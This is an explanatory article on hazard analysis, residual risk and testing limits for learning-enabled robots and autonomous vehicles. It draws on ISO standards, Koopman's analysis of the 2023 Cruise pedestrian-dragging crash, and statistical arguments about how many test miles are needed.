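# Hazard analysis and residual risk in learning-enabled robots and vehicles

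## Learned components and the vocabulary of safety engineering

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out, before a machine goes into use, how it could injure people. Residual risk is the risk that remains after they have taken measures against those injuries. Military, nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the underlying methods, and makers of trains, factory machinery and cars later adapted them. Engineers now apply the same methods to robots and vehicles that run partly on software trained on data. Such a machine can injure someone even when every part works as designed.

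A delivery robot, for example, is a wheeled box that carries groceries along the pavement. A camera films the way ahead. A neural network, trained on many thousands of labelled pictures, marks the people in each frame. A planning program picks a path and speed to avoid them, and a controller turns the plan into commands for the motors and brakes.

The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The team supplied pictures with the people outlined, and a training algorithm adjusted the network's internal numbers until its outputs matched the outlines well enough. Nobody wrote down what a person looks like, so the component has no specification in the usual sense. For a brake controller, engineers can write a document that fixes the correct output for each input, and a tester can check the controller against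 it, but no such document exists for recognising a person. The textbook chapter *Safety*, which uses a delivery robot of this kind as an example, therefore advises engineers to treat every trained model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system for the times when it is wrong.

Learned components can also take over other links of the chain. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, places an autonomous vehicle's sensors, steering and brakes in a bottom layer, with the operating system and device drivers above it. The next layer up handles localisation, perception, prediction, planning and motion control, and a trained model can do any of these jobs.

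In a modular system, each component passes a readable result to the next. The delivery robot's detector outputs a list of people and their positions, so an engineer can log the list, compare it with who was really there, and add a simple rule between the detector and the planner. Some newer robots skip this intermediate step and use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into movement commands. Feng and colleagues report that end-to-end models now control high-level behaviour. Such a model produces no list of pedestrians to check unless its designers train it to. Without that list, engineers can attach a safeguard only to the sensors or the motor commands.

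A robot can run into somebody, which software alone cannot do. Feng and colleagues point out that the same perception model can be harmless on a server but hazardous in a wheeled robot. Safety engineers therefore define their terms for the whole machine in its surroundings.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish most of the standards in this field. Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), which is written for the committees that write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Other documents use different definitions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the vehicle standards and finds that ISO 26262, the main one for car electronics, counts only harm to persons, while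 UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, uses the term "loss" and includes property, the environment and animals.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. This condition is necessary for an accident of this kind but not sufficient, because the robot could repeatedly cross an empty square in that state without injuring anyone.

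In ISO 26262, a hazardous event is a hazard combined with an operational situation. The same hazard gives one hazardous event in an empty square at dawn and another outside a school at half past three, and an engineer would rate them very differently. In Guide 51, however, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and people's exposure to a hazard is called a hazardous situation.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For a single encounter one can write this as a product:

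$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{exposed}) \times P(\text{event} \mid \text{exposed}) \times P(\text{not avoided} \mid \text{event})$$

To illustrate how the factors combine, suppose 200 people a day cross the robot's path, the robot fails to brake for one in 10,000 of them, and nine out of ten people in that position step aside. The expected number of collisions is 200 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.002 a day, or one every 500 days. A fleet of 100 such robots would average one every five days. How much that matters depends on the severity of the collisions, and therefore on the robot's weight and speed.

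Risk reduction is any action that eliminates a hazard or lowers a risk, and it can target any factor in the product. Halving the network's misses halves the collisions. Lowering the top speed, which involves no machine learning, might also halve them if it lets 19 people in 20 step aside, and it would make the remaining collisions less severe.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after these measures. ISO/IEC Guide 51 holds that every product carries some, and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, judged by society's current values. The vehicle standards define safety similarly, as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. Under either definition, a safe machine can still injure someone. Because the word "safety" can be taken to promise freedom from all risk, the guide recommends "protective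 helmet" over "safety helmet".

### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

*Safety* lists several ways the delivery robot can enter its hazardous state: a misjudgement of the right speed for the conditions, a wrong prediction by the pedestrian detector, a bug in the speed controller, or a hardware malfunction in the brakes. Bugs and hardware malfunctions traditionally fall under functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electronic and software functions working correctly or failing safely.

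A brake circuit burning out is a random hardware fault. Nobody can tell when a particular part will fail as it ages, but engineers can measure failure rates over many parts and use them in calculations. A bug is a systematic fault. It comes from a mistake in a requirement, a design or a piece of code, and it takes effect whenever the right conditions recur, in every unit built to that design. The standards mostly prescribe disciplined development to guard against systematic faults, using practices such as reviews, tests and traceable requirements. Adding a second brake circuit protects against the first one burning out, but running a second copy of a faulty program doesn't help because both copies fail at the same moment.

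The missed pedestrian is harder to classify. Koopman and Widen warn that a system trained on few pictures of people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. Nothing has broken, and the code runs as written. Yet the error recurs as a systematic fault would, because every robot in the fleet carries the same network and will tend to miss the same worker.

ISO 21448, the vehicle standard for problems of this kind, calls them functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency, in this case the yellow clothing. ISO (2022) acknowledges in the introduction that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they call for different measures.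 ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, an assumption that fails if the detector was never good enough at detecting people in yellow jackets.

The disagreement extends to the definition of a hazard. In ISO 26262, a hazard is a potential source of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour", which means a failure or a behaviour that departs from the design intent. ISO 21448 uses the same sentence but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" and refers to the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of "the item", the particular system under development. Under the older wording, a team could disagree about whether the robot malfunctioned when it missed the man in yellow. Perhaps it did, because the designers intended it to detect people, but the detector may still have met the detection rate in its specification. Under the newer wording, the team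 doesn't have to settle this, because dangerous behaviour of the vehicle is enough. The newer wording also gives the team much more to look for, and it raises the question of how much a team can improve safety by removing defects (see "Why software without defects can still be unsafe").

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, covers only series-production road vehicles, and ISO 21448 has the same limit. A pavement delivery robot is therefore probably outside the scope of both, and its maker would borrow the concepts without claiming conformity.

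An attacker can also cause the system to miss a pedestrian on purpose. Safety usually covers accidental causes and security covers deliberate ones, and ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to ISO/SAE 21434. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a hostile laser pulse or an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perception failure in a system that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The division is still useful to risk analysts because they can estimate how often an unlucky reflection occurs, whereas an attacker picks the worst moment.

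Safety also differs from reliability, which is how rarely a system or component departs from its specification. The chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve makes even a thin-walled tank safer. The chapter classifies most work on model accuracy and robustness as reliability work, because it reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't address what happens after one. In the delivery robot, a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact serves the same purpose as the relief valve.

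### The order of work

The work begins with a description of the machine, its users and its surroundings. For automated vehicles, the surroundings are described in the operational design domain (ODD), the specific conditions in which the system is designed to function. The delivery robot's ODD might be limited to pavements in one town, in daylight, without ice, at no more than 6 km/h. The description must also cover people who never chose to use the robot and misuse that anyone could foresee. ISO/IEC ask designers to allow for readily predictable behaviour, including that of children, so the description should cover a child climbing on the robot.

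The team then looks for hazards by working forwards from possible component errors to what the robot would do, and backwards from imaginable accidents to their causes. They also rate the risk of each hazardous event. The car industry calls these two steps the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ends with a safety goal and a grade from a fixed scheme for each hazardous event (see "Rating the risk of each hazard").

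When a risk is too high, the team reduces it. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may ignore what they read. Information for users is especially weak protection for a robot among passers-by, who have not seen the manual.

A measure can also create a new risk. A robot that halts whenever its detector is uncertain will hit fewer people but will sometimes halt in the middle of a crossing. Robotaxis have had similar problems. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports from San Francisco's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their operations, a count that later rose to 74, and they treat cars that immobilise themselves and block emergency vehicles as the typical case. None of the reports definitively showed harm to a person, but delaying a fire engine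 is still a risk. After each measure, the team therefore looks for new hazards and rates the risks again.

When the loop ends, somebody has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. Developers commonly justify that judgment in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Monitoring follows release because streets change and no analysis finds every hazard in advance. Car standards have recently put more emphasis on this last stage. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 has a clause on the operation phase that the 2019 version lacked.

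### The main standards

Seven standards come up again and again in this field:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety in all industries, and grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.
- ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, with its own automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), from A to D.
- ISO 21448 deals with vehicle hazards that come from functional insufficiencies, under the title "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), and mentions machine learning by name.
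- ISO 12100 gives the general principles of risk assessment and risk reduction for machinery.
- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, such as the arms on a production line.
- ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which work close to people outside the factory.
- UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles as complete systems and is organised around the safety case, whose writers, as Koopman and Widen observe, have to define for themselves what "safe" means.

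The standards for cars are changing. ISO's catalogue lists ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), as "to be revised". The next edition of the ISO 26262 vocabulary, which the Serbian standards institute lists as ISO's *Road vehicles*, was still a working draft when its comment period closed on 3 March 2026. The draft's scope still refers to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

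## Why software without defects can still be unsafe

Software teams spend much of their time finding and fixing defects, and it is easy to assume that a machine is safe once its software has none left. Philip Koopman, an emeritus faculty member at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against this assumption in his book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025). In Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he said that a team could write code with no defects at all and still have "a set of requirements that are outright dangerous". His argument has four steps:

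1. A defect is a departure from a specification.
2. A specification can omit a hazard.
3. Tests written from the specification do not check for anything it omits.
4. A team can therefore remove every defect and leave the hazard in place.

Koopman's example is a rental scooter that braked abruptly while moving and threw its riders. He says he doesn't remember the details of the recalls and is guessing that a fault in the payment system registered the rider as not having paid, and the scooter jammed on its brake without checking whether it was moving. The developers had required the scooter to stop when nobody had paid and when the rider braked, but had not limited how hard it could brake at speed. A tester working from those requirements would cancel the payment, see the wheel lock, and record a pass.

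This hypothetical contains one ordinary defect, the wrong payment status, but fixing it would not help a rider whose credit really did run out halfway down a hill. In that case the code meets every requirement and the rider still goes over the handlebars. Koopman and his hosts point out that the remedy does not have to involve software, because a brake too weak to throw anyone would remove the hazard.

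Whether software without defects can be unsafe depends on what counts as a defect. Koopman and Widen describe a recall of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which is illegal. The cars did what their developers intended, so an engineer comparing the code with its requirements would find nothing wrong. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines defects more broadly, as any behaviour or design it can associate with a pattern of losses. If "defect" means anything that makes a car unreasonably dangerous, a car without defects is safe by definition, but developers have nothing to test against before release. Koopman's argument is about defects in the narrower sense of bugs that teams log and close.

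The step about tests also has a limit, because testers can find some hazards without a requirement to guide them. Someone who rode the scooter round a car park until the credit ran out would discover this one. Such exploration works for hazards that turn up often, but rare ones can take an impractical amount of driving to find (see "What testing can and cannot show"). *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) quotes Koopman as saying there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety", a remark he made just after a conference talk that June. He doesn't dismiss removing defects, and told his podcast hosts that very bad code is hard to make safe.

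An older form of the argument is Nancy Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety, which the gas tank with thicker walls illustrated. A scooter controller that locks the wheel every time a payment lapses is perfectly reliable, but fewer riders would be thrown if it sometimes failed. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay about Leveson's book of the same name, summarises her view as saying that safety is a property of systems. On this view, an investigator who looks only for a broken part will miss the cause of some accidents, because every part met its specification and the designers overlooked how the parts would behave together.

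### What learning changes

The argument is stronger for trained models, because the team has no complete specification. The delivery robot's designers can give its network a target, such as finding 99.9% of the people in a set of test pictures. A network that misses one person in a thousand meets that target, so no single miss violates it. The team can try to lower the error rate but shouldn't expect it to reach zero.

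Koopman told Embedded that all machine learning is statistical, and that a model with 99% accuracy, which is very good for machine learning, has "six more nines to go" for life-critical use. Taken literally, that means cutting errors from one in 100 to one in 100 million. This is a rule of thumb, and the acceptable error rate for a particular network depends on what other safeguards protect people. If a robot also has a bumper switch and moves at walking pace, its designers can accept more misses than if the network is the only safeguard.

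Retraining a network to correct one fault can also introduce others. A programmer who corrects a hand-written rule can usually trace which other functions use it, but retraining adjusts numbers that the network uses for many different inputs. Extra pictures of people in yellow jackets may therefore change how it handles people in grey coats. As an invented example, suppose the old network misses 100 of the 10,000 people in a test set and the retrained one misses 80. The retrained network may detect 40 people the old one missed but miss 20 the old one detected. The robot is then dangerous in 20 situations it used to handle, even though the average has improved. The team will notice these new failures only if it compares the two networks' results for each person, and even then only for people in the test set.

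### The Cruise dragging case

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in these documents. The main events were as follows, with times in seconds relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

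| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has accelerated to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan with a human driver. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead. |
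| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 18.6 mph and then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

The California DMV gave the same order of events when it suspended Cruise's permit to test driverless cars. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

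Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. This does not prove that the software had no defects, because Exponent relied on data from Cruise and lacked the time to evaluate every aspect of the driving software. The public version of its analysis also has long redactions. Koopman takes the finding as a reason to look beyond implementation defects to functional insufficiencies, the subject of ISO 21448 (see "Hazards that arise without a malfunction").

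### Perception errors and the missing rule

Some of the robotaxi's dangerous behaviour involved no perception error. As the woman crossed its lane, a learned prediction model correctly forecast that she would be out of the way before the car arrived. The car more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane. Koopman argues that this conflicts with a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that it left less time to react to a surprise.

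Almost two seconds before the Nissan in the next lane struck the woman, the robotaxi's software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. According to Exponent, however, the planning software checked only whether either path conflicted with the robotaxi's own, not whether the two might hit each other. The robotaxi therefore held its speed when the collision happened. This looks like a missing requirement, although the redactions make it hard to be sure.

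Perception then failed. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software tracked her only intermittently, and it eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead. Exponent calculates that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed, would have avoided contact. The actual command came about half a second later. Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This seems inconsistent with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before she landed. Exponent also judges that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

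The error that led to the dragging came at the moment of impact. The collision detection software used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where the car had been hit. The car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar, leaving only a raised leg visible, pointing towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact like the one recorded. It was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane edge wrongly, so it drove on to look for a place to stop.

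Exponent explains that the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person, so this movement was not caused by a failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car pulled away even though its software was already handling the collision as one with a person. As far as the public text shows, the design had no rule that kept the car still after such a collision until somebody had established where the person was. Exponent notes that an alert human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would have investigated before driving on.

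Correcting any one of three things would probably have prevented the dragging. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had located the impact correctly. It would already have been in an acceptable place to stop if the map label had been right. A rule to stay still would have kept it from moving, even with both errors. The wrong map label is an ordinary defect, so a thorough search for defects might have prevented this dragging. That search would not have helped someone who fell under a Cruise car in an inner lane, because the same logic would have sent the car to the edge of the road. Better perception would help in more cases, but a car's body will always block some of its sensors' view of the ground beside and beneath it. The rule to stay still protects people even when the car cannot detect them.

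Koopman recommends a rule of this kind, with a short wait for remote staff before the car moves. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could also have prevented the dragging. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over, so a brief delay would have given them a chance to intervene. However, a wait does not guarantee that remote staff will intervene. One assistant reportedly saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor based on the remote team's description.

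Cruise listed the problem under "Description of Defect" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, which covers 950 units of the driving system. Cruise wrote in the same entry that it had designed the car to manoeuvre after a collision to reduce safety risks and disruption, in many cases by pulling over. The car carried out this safety measure as its designers intended.

### Learning from the fleet

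Developers who rely on data from their vehicles have a strong reply to Koopman. Nobody can write a complete specification for a city street, and safety engineers will overlook hazards too. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking the pedestrian through this crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", so a panel of analysts might well have left it off a list of hazards. A fleet of cars records situations that nobody imagined. A human driver who learns from a crash improves only their own driving, but developers can turn each failure into a training example and send the improved software to every car.

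Cruise had some success with this approach. One of its robotaxis had hit the back half of an articulated bus because the software was tracking the front half. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a copy of NHTSA's recall data, lists a recall that April for wrong predictions about articulated vehicles and shows it as complete for all 300 affected vehicles. According to NHTSA, Cruise filed the recall for the dragging crash on 7 November, 36 days after it happened. In a statement published by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the company said it had already installed a software fix on its supervised test fleet.

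This reply weakens the step about tests, because data from the street do not come from the specification and so can reveal hazards that it omits. A developer who acts on these data can keep reducing the number of such hazards. Near misses can also reveal them, without an injury.

However, some hazards are discovered only after they cause harm. Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. The recall covers software produced from October 2021 onwards, so cars may have carried the pullover logic for up to two years before one of them dragged anyone. Near misses would have given little warning, because a car that pulls over after a minor collision with nobody underneath it appears to have behaved well. Many such cases would have encouraged the developers to keep the behaviour.

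Developers also have to draw the right lesson from a crash. A Cruise spokesperson told KQED that the company was looking for improvements in the car's response to "this kind of extremely rare event". It is indeed rare for another car to throw a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path, and developers who define the event that way would naturally train on more crashes like it. But the event can also be defined as a car moving off with a person underneath, which could begin with a cyclist falling at a junction or a drunk person lying in the road. An analyst who starts from what the car might do can identify this second hazard without imagining the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first.

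Retraining may also be the wrong remedy. More examples could make the software better at locating a person after an impact, but some errors would remain, and the developers would still have to decide what the car does when it cannot locate the person. In the summary of a talk about the book *Embodied AI Safety*, Koopman calls for engineers to treat safety as a set of constraints to satisfy rather than a single risk to optimise. Staying still after hitting a person could be one such constraint, but stationary robotaxis block streets and fire engines. Koopman suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have led Cruise to favour pulling over quickly. Fleet data can help estimate how long a stationary car would block the road, but the developers still have to decide how much delay to accept to avoid dragging someone.

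## What testing can and cannot show

Without a complete specification, a team can still test a self-driving car by letting it drive and counting the injuries it causes. But serious accidents are rare per mile even with human drivers, so a car can go a very long way without one and still be more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a car causes deaths at a constant rate of $p$ per mile and that each mile is independent of the others. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is $(1-p)^n$, which is very close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $p$, testers need a run so long that a car with rate $p$ would have only a $1-C$ chance of completing it. Setting $e^{-pn} = 1-C$ and solving for $n$ gives the length of the test:

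$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3, so the test must cover about three times the average distance between deaths at rate $p$. A car with a true rate of exactly $p$ would still have a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, the American traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

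Newer fatality rates hardly change the required mileage. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so the test would take 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, or 294 million miles, although the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second. The rate varies more by state, from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico in NHTSA's 2025 estimates, so the test would take 637 million miles against Rhode Island's drivers and 188 million against New Mexico's.

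These figures all assume that nobody dies during the test. A single death would raise the distance at the 2013 rate from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat the failure-free figure as a lower bound, and also work out how far the cars must drive to measure their rate or to show an improvement on human drivers. Their results, in miles and at 95% confidence, are:

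| Aim of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row is based on an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which no developer could accept in a test. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, it would take 215 billion miles of driving to show it.

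Injuries and crashes are common enough to count, but a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate. A car might avoid most scrapes in car parks and still fail to detect pedestrians at night. By 2015 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles with 11 crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison with human drivers that found the fleet might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but was inconclusive about injuries and deaths.

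At the same pace, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. But a company is unlikely to run that many cars before it sells rides, so the public would be taking part in the test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until many autonomous vehicles are on the road. Robotaxi companies have since begun to build a safety record on the road (see "How much residual risk is acceptable").

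### Earlier limits for software

Aviation engineers met the same problem decades earlier, with a much stricter target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), wrote about flight-control programs at NASA. Such a program is either right or wrong for any given input, but its inputs arrive at random, so its failures do too. If every input has the same small probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the program handles $K$ inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in $t$ hours is:

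$$P = 1 - e^{-Kpt}$$

Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. Testing a single computer would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 computers at once would take 114 years. Cars need less testing because the benchmark is less demanding. At an average speed of 25 mph, the American death rate is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, which is about 2,700 times the failure rate in the aviation target.

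Testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so each further bug takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to predict how reliable programs would become if programmers kept fixing the bugs that testing revealed. As programmers removed six bugs from one program, its failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the predicted time to find the last necessary bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

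Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published a similar limit in 1993, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites on the difficulty of supporting claims of very high dependability. A short calculation shows how such a limit arises. Start with no opinion about a program's failure rate, so that every rate is equally plausible, and then watch it run for $T$ hours without failing. By Bayes' rule, its chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing is:

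$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

An observer who has seen a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, and has no other evidence about it, can give it an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. To put the risk of failure on a ten-hour flight at one in a billion, the observer would need to see 10 billion hours without failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. The calculation assumes that the program and its use stay the same.

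Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest grade, but states in another part that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such techniques.

### Rare surprises

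The formula for test length uses a single rate for all deaths. A real car has many different ways of causing harm, and its developers fix the ones they see. Suppose that hazard type $i$ turns up $r_i$ times per mile on average, and that the developers eliminate it completely the first time it appears. After $M$ miles, there is a chance of $e^{-r_i M}$ that it has not appeared yet, in which case it still adds $r_i$ to the total. The expected rate that remains is the sum over all types:

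$$R(M) = \sum_i r_i e^{-r_i M}$$

How quickly this sum falls depends on how the total is divided. The table compares two invented cars, A and B, that start with the same total rate.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard types | 10 | 10,000 |
| Rate of each type | One per million miles | One per billion miles |
| Total rate at the start | One per 100,000 miles | One per 100,000 miles |
| Types found and fixed in 5 million miles | About 10 | About 50 |
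| Share of the total rate removed | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| Total rate afterwards | One per 15 million miles | One per 100,500 miles |

Car B's developers have fixed five times as many problems as car A's developers, but car B is barely safer than before. They would need 5 billion miles of testing to reduce its failure rate by 99.3%.

Developers can at least find out whether they have this problem, because in this model the rate at which new types of hazard appear equals the hazard rate that remains after the fixes. If car B's developers are still seeing a new type every 100,000 miles after 50 fixes, they know that the fixes have made little difference. Car A's developers would see new types become rare.

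The model makes testing look more effective than it is, because it assumes that developers recognise every hazard at first sight and never introduce another while fixing it. A real car probably has both common and rare hazards, and learned components make the rare ones harder to handle. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that these components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. Training usually reduces the average error over many examples, and a situation that occurs once in a billion miles hardly affects that average.

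A design rule can deal with rare hazards before they appear. Suppose 1,000 of car B's hazard types end with the car driving off while a person lies underneath. A rule to stay still after hitting someone, if it always worked, would remove 10% of the total rate at once, whereas five million miles of finding and fixing hazards removed 0.5%.

### When the software or the city changes

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini, who agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion and points out that their argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Developers of driverless cars keep changing both the cars and how they are used.

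Because retraining can introduce new errors, miles driven safely with an old version of the software don't show that the updated one is safe. If a fleet of 100 cars gets an update every month, it drives about 1.8 million miles on each version. If no one dies in those miles, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the death rate is at most 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the rate for human drivers.

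Discarding all the miles driven before an update would often be too strict. An update that changes only the passenger screen shouldn't affect how the car brakes, and the developers can rerun old recordings to look for differences. But to count the old miles, they have to argue from the design that the update doesn't change the relevant behaviour, and the number of miles doesn't support that argument.

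A new city changes how often each situation occurs. A car that misjudges one tram in every 1,000 could drive 275 million miles in a city without trams and never show this weakness. The same software would misjudge a tram every 100,000 miles in a city where it meets one every 100 miles. According to the National Academies, the validity of a learned component depends on its training data covering every important way situations can vary, which engineers cannot check before deployment.

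### Ways to need fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, accelerated testing, mathematical analysis, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. Several of these methods can greatly reduce the amount of driving needed if certain assumptions hold.

**Simulation.** Developers build a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, draw scenarios from it at random, and count the failures to estimate the risk. They can run many scenarios at once without hurting anyone. For instance, *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) allowed for up to 1.6 million simulated encounters between a worker and a mobile robot. But the estimate is only as good as the model, and *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) warns that differences between the model and reality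 can lead developers to underestimate the risk. For example, if a detector misses people in yellow jackets and the simulator contains none, the simulation won't reveal the problem, however many miles it covers.

Most simulated trips are uneventful, so developers can use importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the difference. Suppose a child runs into the road on one trip in a million, and the car fails in one such case in 100. The true failure rate is then one in 100 million trips, so ordinary simulation would need about 100 million trips to produce a single failure.

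If the developers put a running child into half of the simulated trips, the car fails once in every 200 trips. They have made the situation 500,000 times more common than it is, so they count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. This gives the right answer, 1/200 × 1/500,000 or one in 100 million, with 500,000 times fewer trips. But the developers must know which situations are dangerous and how common they are. If children run out ten times as often as they think, the true risk is ten times their estimate. The estimate also leaves out any dangerous situation that they never simulate.

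A related method, splitting, copies any simulated run that comes close to an accident and continues each copy with different random events. If one run in 100 reaches a near miss and one near miss in 100 becomes a collision, developers can estimate each step from a few thousand runs and multiply the results to get a collision rate of one in 10,000 runs. The method fails for accidents that do not pass through the chosen steps.

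**Accelerated testing.** Testers can feed inputs to a program faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program which receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, could be shown to meet their aviation target after 1.3 years of testing. Testing can't be sped up this way for a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second, because processing them already takes all of its computer's time. Driving software that processes a continuous stream of camera images has much the same limit. Testers also have to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

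Running many copies of a program in parallel accumulates test hours faster. Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten systems on test, but a million copies in data centres would accumulate 10 billion hours in 14 months. Their inputs would have to come from recordings or a simulator, so the result again depends on how well those inputs match the real world.

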